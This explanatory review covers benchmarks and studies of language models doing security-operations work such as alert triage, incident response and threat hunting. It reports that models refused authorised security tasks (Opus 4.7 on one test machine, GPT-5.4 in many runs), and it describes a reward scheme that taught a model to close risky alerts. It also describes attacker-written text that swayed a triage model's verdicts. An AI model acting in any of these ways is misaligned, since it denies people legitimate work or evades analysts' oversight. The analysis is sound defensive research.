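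GPT-4.1 was about a year and a half old when the results came out. Newer models may handle empty searches better without special instructions, but the researchers tested other models only with AIDA. They also didn't test analysts on the same alerts, so we don't know whether people would have missed more or fewer than 40%. Tsegai and colleagues present AIDA as support for analysts and recommend human review of decisions with serious consequences.

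### Finding everything the intruder left

Triage needs only a yes or a no, but after a confirmed break-in, responders have to find everything the intruder left on the machine. Most of it will not have set off an alert. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested models on this work in *SecRespond*, using ten computers they had set up and broken into with attacks that resembled those on 372 real cloud machines. On one of the ten, the attacker guessed a weak password, installed a program that mines cryptocurrency and set up three ways for it to come back after a restart.

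Each model received a copy of the disk, along with alerts and scan results from a security product. It had to report what had happened, list the machine's weaknesses and write a plan for repairing it. The researchers designed the attacks so that only 30% to 40% of the attacker's actions set off alerts. The rest left traces only on the disk, where the model had to look for them without an alert to point to them.

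Security experts broke the ten cases down into 280 checkpoints. At each one, a model could earn up to three points for detection (finding the problem, giving enough evidence and identifying the cause) and up to two more for a correct and complete repair. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest of the 23 models, at 72.4%, the average of its 79.0% for detection and 65.7% for repair.

That score covers only nine computers, because Opus 4.7 refused to work on the tenth, where a malicious software package had spread and stolen passwords. If the refusal counted as zero, as it would for a company in the middle of a break-in, Opus 4.7's score would be about 65%, below the 68% that the older Claude Opus 4.6 earned on all ten. No model found and repaired everything on any of the computers.

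Averaged over all the models, detection was 75.4% for what Wang and colleagues call intrusion entities, such as malicious files, running programs and the addresses they contact. It was only 58.8% for persistence mechanisms, which an intruder leaves behind to get back in, such as a scheduled task that reinstalls the malicious program every night. Such a task does nothing until it runs, so it is less likely to set off an alert than a program that is mining cryptocurrency. The researchers found that models followed leads from the alerts and rarely checked the whole machine.

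Partial success is worth less here than in most tests because an intruder needs only one way back in. If the intruder has left three and a responder has an 80% chance of finding each, independently, the responder will find all three only about half the time.

Every model did worse at planning repairs than at detection. GPT-5.5 scored 70.7% on detection and 36.0% on repair. The models usually began with a correct step, such as stopping the malicious program or deleting its file, but left out the rest, which might include changing the stolen passwords, blocking the intruder's connections and making sure the company's own services still worked. As in the premature dismissals in ALERT-BENCH, the models stopped once they had a plausible answer.

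Three of the language models being tested also graded the reports. Any two of them gave the same score on 72% to 75% of checkpoints, and none noticeably favoured models from its own developer. A security expert who graded a sample without seeing their scores differed from them by only 0.15 points on average. The grades therefore seem reliable, though only one expert checked them.

The main results compare the models with a conventional scanner, which searches a disk for known malicious files and bad settings, and include no human responders. The scanner scored 43.6% for detecting intrusion entities and only 2.1% for persistence mechanisms, so the models are a large improvement on it. Without a human score, it is impossible to tell from this test whether 72.4% is better or worse than a tired incident responder would manage.

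Wang and colleagues then gave some of the models written routines from a working incident-response team. The routines described how to search a machine and organise repairs, but contained no information about the ten test computers. With the routines, Opus 4.7's detection of persistence mechanisms rose from 68% to 88%, and its score for removing them from 49% to 75%. GPT-5.4's repair score on the cryptocurrency machine rose from 26% to 83%.

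So a good part of what looked like poor judgement was the lack of a checklist. The Dreyfus brothers thought that written rules could take a person only as far as competence. On this evidence, many models were still below that level and gained a lot from being told what a competent responder does. With the routines, however, GLM-5.1's detection score fell by 12 points on one computer and 11 on another. The researchers suspect that the model stopped at the end of the list, although the intruder had left kinds of traces that the list didn't cover.

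### Hunting with less and less help

In all of these tests, the model started from an alert or a known break-in. Threat hunters have to start without either. Tests of related work vary considerably in how much help they give the model. *ExCyTIn-Bench*, for example, has 7,542 questions about attacks recorded in 57 tables of logs. The model has to find the answers itself, but it knows from each question that there is something to find.

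*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) gave models less guidance but supplied the relevant stretch of log, so they didn't have to search for it. The 51 cases were prepared from Windows and Linux logs, some with an attack and some without. The stretch supplied was often only the 20 seconds around the attack. The model had to judge whether an alert was real, or find every sign of persistence, data theft or lateral movement (an intruder moving from one machine to another). All five models tested dated from 2025.

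When given the evidence, the models tended to be too suspicious. About half of the cases came from a large public collection of logs, and on those, all five models recognised all five real attacks in the triage task. But Gemini 2.5 Pro also raised the alarm on 116 of 145 harmless stretches of log, so its recognising every attack is little evidence of skill. GPT-5 raised false alarms on 12, which is still 8%.

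The researchers studied 19 false alarms that at least four of the models shared, and in 18 of them the models relied heavily on what something was called. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, described a scheduled task named "clear_logs" as "the most damning evidence". An analyst at that company would presumably know what the task was for. This mistake resembles flagging the nightly backups, though here the models had even less information about the organisation.

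Most false alarms were not shared this way, and about 350 came from only one or two of the five models. Requiring several models to agree would therefore remove many false alarms, but it might also miss more attacks. In ALERT-BENCH, the majority vote missed 31 more attacks than the simplest method.

The models were suspicious but missed most of the 19 lateral movements in the public logs. Gemini 2.5 Flash found the most, 7, but also made 30 false reports. GPT-5 found 1. Yet both Gemini models found all five movements that the researchers had staged in their own laboratory. Each laboratory case held one movement, while the public cases held several, which may explain the difference. A model that reported the most obvious movement and then stopped would do well on the laboratory cases and badly on the public ones. The researchers did not test this explanation.

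For most models, counting events they had marked as moderately suspicious, as well as those they had marked as highly suspicious, added false alarms and caught few or no further attacks. The models had apparently overlooked the missed attacks altogether, so asking them to report more of their doubts would not have helped much.

The format of the logs also affected the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro found all five laboratory cases of persistence in the raw Linux logs, with no false alarms. In a condensed version of the same logs, it found four and raised eight false alarms. Llama 4 Maverick did better with the condensed version. Anand and colleagues therefore warn against using their scores to rank models. To find out how well a model investigates, a SOC has to test it on the SOC's own logs, in the format the model will receive.

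In the hardest of these tests, the *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026), agents search a database of raw Windows logs and report the exact times of the malicious events. They get no questions to guide them and no preselected logs. The test uses 106 real attack procedures, covering 12 of the tactics, or broad aims, into which security specialists divide an attack. To pass, a model must find more than half of the malicious events for every tactic. The best of the first five models tested reached that threshold for five tactics, and the other four reached it for none.

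Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn't ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* describes a larger round, with 11 leading models and more than 880 runs, in which none of the models passed. Simbian, which developed the test, sells software for security operations, so it has some interest in showing that a model alone is not enough. The pass mark is also odd. A model could excel at eleven tactics and fail because of the twelfth, and a hunter doesn't need to find every malicious event, since one may be enough to reveal the intruder and start an investigation. But missing half of the events in a category is still a poor result, and a model that does so for most categories could easily leave an intruder undetected.

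Developers may simply have given threat hunting less attention. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and found that security agents cluster in work where results are quick to check, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses. The results of threat hunting seldom are.

Written procedures seem to help here, as they did in *SecRespond*. *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (2025) reports better results when models follow a fixed sequence of analytical steps than when they reason freely. But organisations hunt mainly for intruders their existing rules missed. A model that follows a procedure closely will look where the procedure's writers thought to look, and a capable intruder will try to avoid those places.

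## Unfamiliar attacks and opponents who try to deceive

An intruder can be hard to predict in two ways. The attack may be of a type the defenders have never seen, as when a burglar comes in through the roof and the guard has only ever watched the doors. Or the intruder may have worked out how the defenders judge events and adapted the attack accordingly, as when a burglar knows that the guard checks only badges and brings a good copy.

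Once a new type of attack is known, defenders can write a rule for it or train a model on it. This helps much less against an opponent who notices the change and adapts again. The two problems also need different tests. Researchers can test how a system copes with new attacks by leaving some attack types out of its training data, but to test it against an adaptive opponent, they need an attacker who sees the system's verdicts and responds to them.

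### A simulated company with 26 types of attack

In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) ran both kinds of test on a simulated company modelled on Google's published descriptions of its own systems. The company has 200 employees, 343 laptops and workstations, and 166 servers, which together produce about 415,000 log entries a day. The simulator adds 26 types of attack, such as an unknown device logging in to an employee's account or a service reading far more data than usual. It also adds harmless events that resemble attacks, like nightly backups. Because the simulator creates the attacks, it has a complete record of which log entries belong to them, which no real SOC has.

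Canale scores each system mainly by the share of attacks it finds while raising no more than ten false alarms a day, which is a demanding limit. A set of 29 simple rules, each of which checks one log entry at a time, found 73% of the attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day, and it found none within the limit.

A language model can't read 415,000 entries a day at a reasonable price, so an ordinary program first combines the weak signals. Each signal has a weight *w* between 0 and 1, which is lower if the rule behind it fires often. When a signal concerns some person or machine, the program updates that person's or machine's risk *r*:

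new risk = 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *w*).

Two signals with a weight of 0.5 each therefore raise the risk from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.75, which is enough for an alert. The risk halves every six hours, so older signals count for less. This method found 49% of the attacks within the limit of ten false alarms.

### Fewer false alarms and fewer attacks

In the last stage, the language model received each alert with up to 25 of the log entries behind it and some facts about the people and machines involved, such as an employee's role and usual hours. It could label the alert malicious, harmless or in need of review. Canale tried two Google models, the small Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and the larger Gemini 4, on a two-day run with 73 attacks, 39 of which the earlier stage had detected. In the table, an attack counts as lost if the model closed every alert about it.

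| Arrangement | False alarms a day | Detected attacks lost, of 39 |
|---|---|---|
| No language model | 32.7 | 0 |
| Flash-lite | 2.7 | 17 |
| Flash-lite, closing only lower-risk alerts and only at high confidence | 7.3 | 11 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 12 |
| Gemini 4, able to search for more evidence | 9.3 | 9 |
| Gemini 4, with severe signals sent straight to analysts | 2.0 | 9 |

When used as plain filters, the models removed about 90% of the false alarms from the analysts' queue, but they also removed between 31% and 44% of the detected attacks. GPT-4.1 also closed cases too readily in the test by Tsegai and colleagues, but there it often searched in the wrong place and found nothing. In the filtering test, the evidence came with the alert, so bad searching can't be the whole explanation. Every log entry the models cited was real, but they judged signs of an attack to be harmless.

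A SOC with time for ten false alarms a day would have seen more attacks without Gemini 4 as a plain filter. If its analysts had read the alerts with the highest risk scores until they reached ten false alarms a day, they would have seen 30 of the 73 attacks. With Gemini 4 as the filter, they would have seen 27, and with flash-lite, 22. This comparison slightly favors ranking by risk score, because the best cut-off was chosen with hindsight. The models would have spared the analysts most of the ten daily false alarms, but that does not make up for the additional attacks missed.

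With only 39 attacks from a single run, the true shares could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower. In the same run, when Canale withheld local facts about roles, working hours and equipment, the share of all attacks that survived flash-lite's triage fell from 30% to 21%, and the number of false alarms did not fall. Those facts were all in the company's records, so this gives some support to the practitioners who blamed the model's errors on missing data.

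### Attacks left out of the training

Nobody outside Google can say which attacks are new to Gemini, so Canale also trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on alerts from ten other simulated runs, leaving ten of the 26 attack types out of the training data.

The training had two stages. In supervised training, the model saw each alert with the right answer. In reinforcement learning, it produced several answers to the same alert, a program scored them, and the training made high-scoring answers more likely. The next table shows how often the model wrongly closed alerts about attacks and how often it correctly closed harmless ones.

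| Training | Familiar attack alerts closed, of 170 | Unfamiliar attack alerts closed, of 83 | Harmless alerts closed, of 159 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, one pass through the data | 11% | 36% | 89% |
| Supervised, two passes | 2% | 13% | 89% |
| One supervised pass, then reinforcement learning (six runs) | 14–34% | 43–86% | 94–99% |

Before this training, the model closed all 83 of the unfamiliar attack alerts and 99% of the harmless ones. After one supervised pass on *other* attacks, it closed 36% of the unfamiliar attack alerts and 89% of the harmless ones. After a second pass, it closed 13% of the unfamiliar attack alerts and still closed nearly as many of the harmless ones. So the model learnt something about attacks in general, and the engineer who said a model can't identify what it has no data on was too pessimistic. But it still did several times worse on unfamiliar attacks than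 on familiar ones, and reinforcement learning worsened its results on both in every run.

The 83 alerts are a narrow sample. They come from only four attack types, because the other six never produced an alert. Of the 83, 56 involve one type, in which an employee uses emergency access when there is no emergency. After one supervised pass, the model closed 25 of those 56 but only 5 of the other 27, and the second rate is fairly close to its error rate on familiar attacks.

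This one type of attack is also especially hard to recognize because the simulator includes engineers who use emergency access during genuine outages. A model trained without the attack may have been trained only on harmless uses of emergency access. An analyst has the same trouble with an intruder who uses a stolen password. Such attacks are hard to detect because they resemble something familiar and harmless, and more experience of the harmless version may make them harder still.

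### What the reward encouraged

Canale suggests that the scoring in the reinforcement stage taught the model to close alerts. For each verdict, the program gave these points:

| Verdict | If the alert is an attack | If it is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Close it | −1 | +1 |
| Send it for review | +0.5 | 0 |
| Call it malicious | +1 | −0.5 |

(The model could also gain or lose points for the evidence it cited, which the calculation leaves out.) Let *p* be the probability that the alert is an attack. Closing it earns +1 with probability 1 − *p* and −1 with probability *p*, which averages 1 − 2*p*. Sending it for review averages 0.5*p*. Closing is the better choice when

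1 − 2*p* > 0.5*p*,

that is, whenever *p* is below 0.4. An alert with a 30% chance of being an attack earns 0.4 points on average if the model closes it and 0.15 if the model asks for a review. For a break-in that costs $500,000 and a review that costs $50, the earlier calculation allowed dismissal only below 1 in 10,000. The reward tolerated 4,000 times as much risk.

It also gave asking a person to review an alert the highest average score only when the chance of an attack, *p*, was between 40% and 50%. Above 50%, calling the alert malicious scored higher, with an average of 1.5*p* − 0.5.

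If unfamiliar attacks look less like attacks to the model, more of them will fall below the 40% line, and a model that has learnt to follow the reward will close them. Canale offers this as a hypothesis, and the evidence is mixed. He repeated two of the runs with the penalty for closing an attack raised from 1 to 5, which lowers the line to about 15%. The share of unfamiliar attacks wrongly closed fell from 57% to 43% in one run and rose from 68% to 70% in the other.

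The heavier penalty may have had little effect because this kind of reinforcement learning compares each answer with the other seven answers to the same alert and rescales the differences. If seven answers ask for a review and one closes an attack, the closure scores 2.47 standard deviations below the average whether the penalty is 1 or 5. The size of the penalty matters only when the eight answers include at least three different scores. Also, at most 39 of the 320 groups of eight answers in each run gave the model anything to learn from.

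However, when Canale included all the attack types in the supervised training, the same reinforcement stage reduced wrongful closures from 27% to 16% in a single run. Perhaps the reward moves a model's closure rate towards some middle value, whether it starts higher or lower, but nobody has shown this.

Whatever the cause, a reward that favors closing an alert with a 39% chance of being an attack is a bad one. With a penalty of *c* for closing an attack, the reward favors closing any alert whose chance of being an attack is below 1/(*c* + 1.5). A company that wanted a threshold of 1 in 10,000 would therefore need a penalty of about 10,000 and a training method that takes the size of the penalty into account. Before training starts, somebody has to decide how bad a missed attack is, because the model will not learn this from the alerts.

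*Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations* also starts from the concern that some triage errors do more harm than others. Its policy, which was trained by reinforcement learning and is not a language model, escalated almost none of the harmless alerts at its main setting and did better on this measure than two conventional methods. A policy that had only learnt to close alerts would get the same figure, so the policy also needs to be tested on held-out attacks.

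### A fixed rule in front of the model

Canale then built a complete system that limits the model's authority. Rare and severe signals go straight to analysts, as does any alert with a risk of 0.9 or more. The model judges the rest, and may close an alert only if it states a confidence of at least 90%. The earlier stages are also better, with rules adjusted to the company's normal activity and a program that raises suspicion of people and machines connected to suspicious ones.

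In three two-day runs with 209 attacks, the earlier stages detected 127. Of these, 102 reached the analysts regardless of the model's verdict, and only 25 depended on it. Gemini 4 cut false alarms from 17.8 a day to 5.8 and filtered out none of the 25. After fixing the design, Canale generated three new runs, in which the model filtered out four attacks. Overall, 61% of the attacks reached the analysts in the original runs and 57% in the new ones.

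A clean record on 25 attacks is compatible with a true loss rate above 10%, so the four losses are not very surprising. In the original runs, the model closed 109 of the 395 alerts (28%) that showed it evidence of an attack. It lost no attacks because every attack whose alert it closed had another alert still open. The rule and the duplicate alerts protected the company despite the model's poor judgement.

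Duplicates added to the analysts' workload, since most of the roughly 124 alerts they received each day were about attacks they had already seen from another angle. A real SOC would want to merge all the alerts about one incident, as Canale recommends. But if it merged them before the model gave its verdict, one wrong verdict could close the whole incident, and much of the protection that duplicates provide would be lost.

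The system did far worse on attacks that its designer had not had in mind. Canale wrote 16 attack types before adjusting the detection rules and ten afterwards. In the original runs, the complete system found 113 of 128 attacks of the earlier types (88%) and 14 of 81 of the later ones (17%). Using Gemini 4 changed neither number. Nearly all the unfamiliar attacks it missed had set off no alert, so the model had nothing to assess, and neither would an experienced analyst in its place.

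Hand-tuned rules without any language model fell just as steeply, from 85% to 22%. These rules caught what the people who wrote them had thought of. The program that combines signals across people and machines fell from 97% to 30%. Practitioners are probably right to expect language models to fail on unprecedented attacks, but other methods share this weakness.

The later attacks may also be harder to detect for reasons other than being new. In three of the ten types, the intruder copies data in bulk and leaves traces in only one log, and no rule checked the volume of data recorded there. Canale later added a check that compares the amount of data with what is normal at that hour. The system then found 29 of 39 such attacks in another set of runs, with no extra false alarms.

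### Speed against attacks contained

So far the model has only sorted alerts. Canale also simulated what would happen in the two-day run with 73 attacks if the model's verdicts triggered a response.

| | A person reviews every alert | The model acts on its own verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to contain an attack | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Human reviews a day | 76 | 6 |

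The model contained 17 attacks and the person contained 32, but the model saved about 20 minutes on each attack it contained. If the person also contained those 17, the model's speed makes up for the 15 attacks it missed only if saving 20 minutes matters at least about 88% as much as containing an attack. That might be true of ransomware that is already encrypting files, but it seems unlikely for a slow theft of data. The model also isolated an innocent person or machine about twice a day, such as an engineer dealing with an outage.

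The person in this comparison is also simulated, with a delay drawn from working hours and none of a real analyst's mistakes. Still, the table suggests that a company could keep the speed and avoid at least some of the lost attacks by letting the model isolate machines but not close alerts, though it would give up most of the saving in reviews.

### How far the simulation carries

The study is a preprint by one author, who was testing his own design. He reports its failures prominently and has published the code and results, so bias is a smaller concern than the simulation. The two-day runs contain about 49 attacks a day on a company of 200 people, and more than half of the alerts that reached the model in the first test were about real attacks. At the Illinois centre, analysts could tie only one alert in 10,000 to a successful attack. The share of attacks that a model loses might therefore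 carry over to a real company, but the number of false alarms for each real attack would not.

The simulated logs are also complete, and every entry shows who or what it concerns. The detection stages performed poorly on real logs. Los Alamos National Laboratory has released 58 days of login records from its network, including activity by a "red team" of authorised attackers. Even when allowed 100 false alarms a day, Canale's programs raised only one correct alert, which covered 19 of 169 recorded intrusions. On records from a single computer in a US defence research programme, one method detected all three labelled attacks but raised 109 false alarms a day. No method detected any of the three with a limit of ten false alarms a day.

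The comparison puts the design at a slight disadvantage, because it combines many logs and had only one here. But none of these runs included a language model, so the study doesn't show how a model would judge unfamiliar attacks in real records. It also doesn't show how analysts would judge the simulated ones.

### Deceiving a model and deceiving a person

An adaptive opponent poses a different problem because they try to deceive whoever makes the judgement. Canale found that plausible text from an attacker can sway a model's verdict, even when the model is told to trust nothing it reads. Limiting the model's authority helped here too. In the complete system, an adaptive attacker tried to hide seven attacks whose detection depended on the model, and failed to hide any of them. In two of the seven, it got the model to close the targeted alert, but both attacks had another alert that the attacker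 could not influence. The test covered only seven attacks, and the attacker was a small model with a tight budget.

People fall for plausible stories too. In April 2025, attackers got into the British retailer Co-op by ringing its service desk and posing as an employee. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Inside the Scattered Spider Playbook*, a Co-op executive told Parliament that the impostor answered several security questions correctly and had the employee's account reset. The company noticed malicious activity about an hour later. If that report is right, the service desk followed its procedure, but the procedure relied on facts an attacker could find out. Ghanem's question about who controls the evidence applies to people as much as to models.

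In other cases, the attacker poses as the help desk to deceive an ordinary employee. Google's threat researchers described a group that did this through Microsoft Teams from December 2025, as reported in Help Net Security's *Attackers use MS Teams, fake mailbox repair utility to breach organizations* (2026). Cisco's incident responders saw several such cases in the third quarter of 2026, one of which ended in ransomware. The callers seemed to know little about their victims beyond names and email addresses, according to Help Net Security's *Fake IT help desk callers got by on little more than names* (2026).

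Attackers also adapt to human judgement. The Hacker News' *SLH Offers $500–$1,000 Per Call to Recruit Women* (2026) reports that one criminal group was hiring women to telephone help desks. The security company Dataminr thinks the group wanted callers who don't sound like the attackers staff have learnt to expect. Recognising situations from experience works well for a fire commander, but an attacker who finds out what an expert recognises can exploit it.

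These cases don't show how often people are fooled, because failed calls rarely make the news, but email experiments do measure this. In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), participants mistook 25% of phishing emails for legitimate ones and 11% of legitimate emails for phishing. *JEV vs. LLMs* (2026) tested four automatic systems, three of them general-purpose language models, which caught 92% to 98% of phishing emails. But only 65% to 71% of the emails they flagged were phishing. The reported averages imply that the three language models flagged roughly 40% of the legitimate emails.

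The models missed fewer attacks, then, and raised far more false alarms. Signal detection theory offers a way to separate real discernment from mere readiness to raise the alarm. Its usual measure is

*d′* = *z*(share of phishing caught) − *z*(share of legitimate emails flagged),

where *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. It comes to about 1.9 for the people and 1.8 for the language models. The two studies used different emails, so this is a rough comparison, but it gives no reason to think that the models were better at telling the two apart. They were more suspicious. An office where most email is genuine could not live with that many false alarms, and *JEV vs. LLMs* accordingly recommends such systems for triage, with safeguards before any automatic blocking.

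Language models are also making deception more convincing. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), which recruited 70 participants, people found real phishing emails clearly more suspicious than harmless ones, but emails that a language model had written for a particular victim slightly less suspicious than harmless ones. People do little better than guess when judging whether voices and video are fake. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) cites a review of many experiments in which they were right about 55.5% of the time.

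In conversation, models have tended to be too trusting. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) notes that few studies have tested AI on lies, and describes one in which early chatbots believed almost everything, even when given instructions meant to make them suspicious. In *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026), school pupils played a live game in which some players were secretly language models. Three models that read the same games identified the impostors better than chance but much less well than the pupils, and in many versions of the test they did barely better than if they had assumed everyone was human. These were small or older models, so a current one might do better. The email filters, by contrast, were too suspicious, so how trusting a model is seems to depend a lot on the task and the instructions.

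Having a person make the final decision doesn't necessarily help against a liar. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people used a model's advice to judge whether statements were lies. They were scored on the chance that a random lie was rated more suspicious than a random true statement, so guessing scores 0.5. An accurate model scored 0.90 alone, but the people it advised scored 0.76. A poor model scored 0.54 alone, and the people it advised scored 0.57. People partly followed the better advice but lost much of its benefit, often by rejecting correct accusations. Security staff who investigate attacks for a living may be less reluctant to accuse.

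A company can also limit the harm that a successful deception does. In August 2026, callers who claimed to be named members of the security team at ReliaQuest, itself a security company, persuaded one employee to enter a password on a fake page and approve the login. ReliaQuest said the attackers could see a list of applications but could not open any, because only devices the company already trusted could do that, according to Help Net Security's *ShinyHunters taunts ReliaQuest after its own employee falls for social engineering attack* (2026). The attackers say they got further. If ReliaQuest is right, a rule about devices stopped them after a trained employee's judgement had failed, and it would have worked equally well if they had deceived a model.

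## Whether models know when they are out of their depth

A model that noticed when a case was beyond it would depend less on such rules, because it could stop and ask for help. It can do something like the fire lieutenant's retreat by stating low confidence, declining to answer, or stopping when what it finds no longer fits its instructions. Researchers can test the first two with ordinary questions. The best evidence on whether models stop comes from tests that went wrong in 2026, when agents attacked real organisations.

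### Scoring a stated probability

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model states 90% confidence in each of a thousand verdicts, about 900 are right. A common measure is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better.

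Suppose a model gives ten verdicts, states a confidence of 0.9 each time, and gets six right. Each right verdict adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81, so the average, called the Brier score, is 0.33. If the model had stated 0.6 instead, each right verdict would have added 0.16 and each wrong one 0.36, for an average of 0.24. Lower is better, so the score improves with the same verdicts because the stated confidence now matches the share that were right.

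Write *c* for the true chance that a verdict is right and *q* for the stated confidence. The expected score is

*c*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *c*)*q*² = *c*(1 − *c*) + (*q* − *c*)².

The last term is the penalty for misstating confidence, and it is zero only when *q* equals *c*. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) uses the Brier score because overstating and understating confidence both worsen it.

But a model can be perfectly calibrated and still be little help to an analyst. If it states a confidence of 0.6 for all ten verdicts, an analyst with time to check five can't tell which five to choose. Suppose instead it states 0.8 for five verdicts, four of which are right, and 0.4 for the other five, two of which are right. It is still calibrated and gets six right, but the score falls to 0.20 and the analyst can check the five verdicts with lower confidence. *CALIBER* (2026) therefore also measures whether right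 answers tend to receive higher confidence than wrong ones.

Calibration and Brier scores are also less informative when attacks are rare. If one alert in a thousand is an attack, a system that gives every alert a 0.1% chance of being one is calibrated and has a Brier score of about 0.001, close to the perfect score of 0, yet it can't distinguish attacks from harmless events. The score also barely changes when a system is 99.99% confident that a harmless alert is harmless instead of 99.9%, though that difference can affect whether someone should review the alert. If a break-in costs $500,000 and a review costs $50, the expected loss from dismissing an alert is $500 at 99.9% confidence, so someone should review it. At 99.99%, the expected loss is $50, the same as the cost of the review.

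### How far to trust a model's confidence

The evidence from security work is patchy because most security tests score verdicts, not probabilities. A small Google model still missed attacks when Canale let it close alerts only at high confidence. The models he trained himself always stated 90% confidence, so a rule requiring 90% or higher would never have stopped them from closing an alert.

*An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) sets out a more direct method for programming. It compares a model's confidence with test results, groups the answers into ten confidence bands, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands. A model that is always certain but right only 20% of the time has a gap of 0.8. The model in the example, with a stated confidence of 0.9 and six correct answers out of ten, has a gap of 0.3.

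A company could also ask a model for its chance of success before the work starts. In *Blind Spots* (2026), each model sees only the instructions for a command-line task and estimates its chance of success five times. The researchers compare the average with how often the model succeeds over repeated attempts. A SOC could use such estimates to decide which cases to give to a model. But they would only show whether the model can tell hard-looking cases from easy-looking ones, so they could miss a case like the lieutenant's fire, which looked ordinary until water failed to work on it.

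METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, informally compares models with people in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the July attack on Hugging Face. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and gave much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent missed a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators believe that a reasonable person with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors and written "substantially more calibrated" reports, though they did not measure this. They add that they could not have done the work in six days without the models.

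Models' confidence is a more reliable guide on general questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found a strong positive relationship between models' stated confidence and their accuracy, although the models were overconfident on some tasks, including logical reasoning. On a set of questions with four levels of difficulty, confidence fell as the questions got harder, but accuracy fell further. At the hardest level, average confidence was 34.2%, and accuracy was even lower. If this carries over to alerts, models will be most overconfident about unfamiliar attacks, which is where a SOC most needs to be warned that the model may be wrong.

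The models also tended to round their estimates to the nearest 5%, much as people do. This is precise enough for many purposes, but not for dismissing alerts. The lowest nonzero estimate such a model can give is 1 in 20, which is 500 times the highest risk at which a SOC could dismiss an alert if a break-in would cost $500,000 (1 in 10,000). The SOC would have to use the model's record on planted attacks to work out the real risk at each estimate.

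People show the same weakness on hard questions. Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff reported in the 1970s that people were most overconfident on the hardest questions and could be underconfident on easy ones. Professional training doesn't always correct this. In a 1981 study, doctors estimated the chance that patients with a cough had pneumonia, and the true rate was far below their estimates even where they were most confident. (They may have leaned towards pneumonia because missing it is dangerous, as analysts are supposed to lean towards escalating.) Weather forecasters, by contrast, were very well calibrated in forecasting rain. They find out the next day whether they were right, while an analyst who dismisses an alert usually doesn't find out. An analyst's feeling of certainty is therefore no better a standard for a model than the model's own stated confidence.

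### Declining to answer

A model's stated doubt helps only if it changes what happens next, and the simplest way to do this is to let the model decline to answer. Agents in SIABench could give up on a question, but GPT-5 ended without an answer in only about a fifth of the cases it couldn't solve.

A fair test has to penalize each refusal, because otherwise a model could look well calibrated by skipping the hard questions. *ConfidenceBench* treats a refusal on its four-choice questions as a random guess at 25% confidence, which has an expected score of 0.1875 (lower is better). A random guess at 90% confidence has an expected score of 0.61, so a model scores better by declining than by guessing randomly with high confidence.

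It also favors refusal over some informative answers. A model that honestly reports 50% confidence has an expected score of 0.25, which is worse than the score for refusing. By the formula above, a model would do better to refuse any question on which its chance of being right is between 25% and 75%, even though a half-sure answer to a four-choice question is more informative than a guess. In a SOC, the decision about when the model hands over a case should depend on how much work a review takes and how much harm a miss causes, and a general calibration score can't determine that threshold.

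Models refuse many tasks because of policy rather than doubt, as Claude Fable 5 does with attack challenges. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 refused two or three of every five runs of authorised security testing, on the grounds that the work could enable an attack. A SOC that counted these refusals as caution would overestimate how well the model knows its limits.

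Dahiya and colleagues also complain that models answered "potentially vulnerable" when the researchers wanted a yes or a no. That may have been the right answer, because a short piece of code often doesn't show whether another part of the program has already checked the data that reaches it. By contrast, the researchers trained their own defensive model to call code harmless whenever it is unsure. This reduces false alarms, but whoever reads the verdict can't tell a confident "harmless" from a doubtful one. In triage, the alerts that most need a person's review would be hidden among those that don't need it.

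### Flaws that are not there

The May 2026 study tested six general models and two that the researchers had specialised for security. In the first part, seven of the eight models judged 150 short functions, 72 of which were harmless.

| Model | Harmless functions reported as flawed, of 72 | Real flaws found, of 78 | Share of reports that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' defensive model | 7 | 66 | 10% |
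| Codex 5.3 | 11 | 64 | 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 | 70 | 22% |
| GPT-5.4 | 24 | 58 | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 | 71 | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31 | 72 | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 33 | 70 | 32% |

The general models raised false alarms on 15% to 46% of the harmless functions. They did worst on C code, where four of the six flagged nearly everything. Dahiya and colleagues suggest that the models react to common C habits, such as managing memory by hand, whether or not the code has a flaw. Models reading the logs similarly took a task's name as proof of an attack. In both cases, the models reached a firm verdict from a surface feature that often goes with danger.

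The last column makes every model look better than it is, because more than half of the functions had a flaw. If only one in a hundred had a flaw, about 95% of Codex's reports and about 92% of the defensive model's would be false, and a programmer would soon stop reading them.

In the second part, agents attacked five web applications containing 118 known flaws. An agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro followed written procedures for each type of flaw and judged the results itself. It found 48 flaws and reported another 45 that weren't real. The researchers then had an ordinary program compare the application's responses and decide whether there was a flaw, while the model still chose what to try. With Anthropic's Claude Code as the agent, this arrangement confirmed 68 flaws, compared with the 83 Claude Code found when it judged the results itself and had some extra tools.

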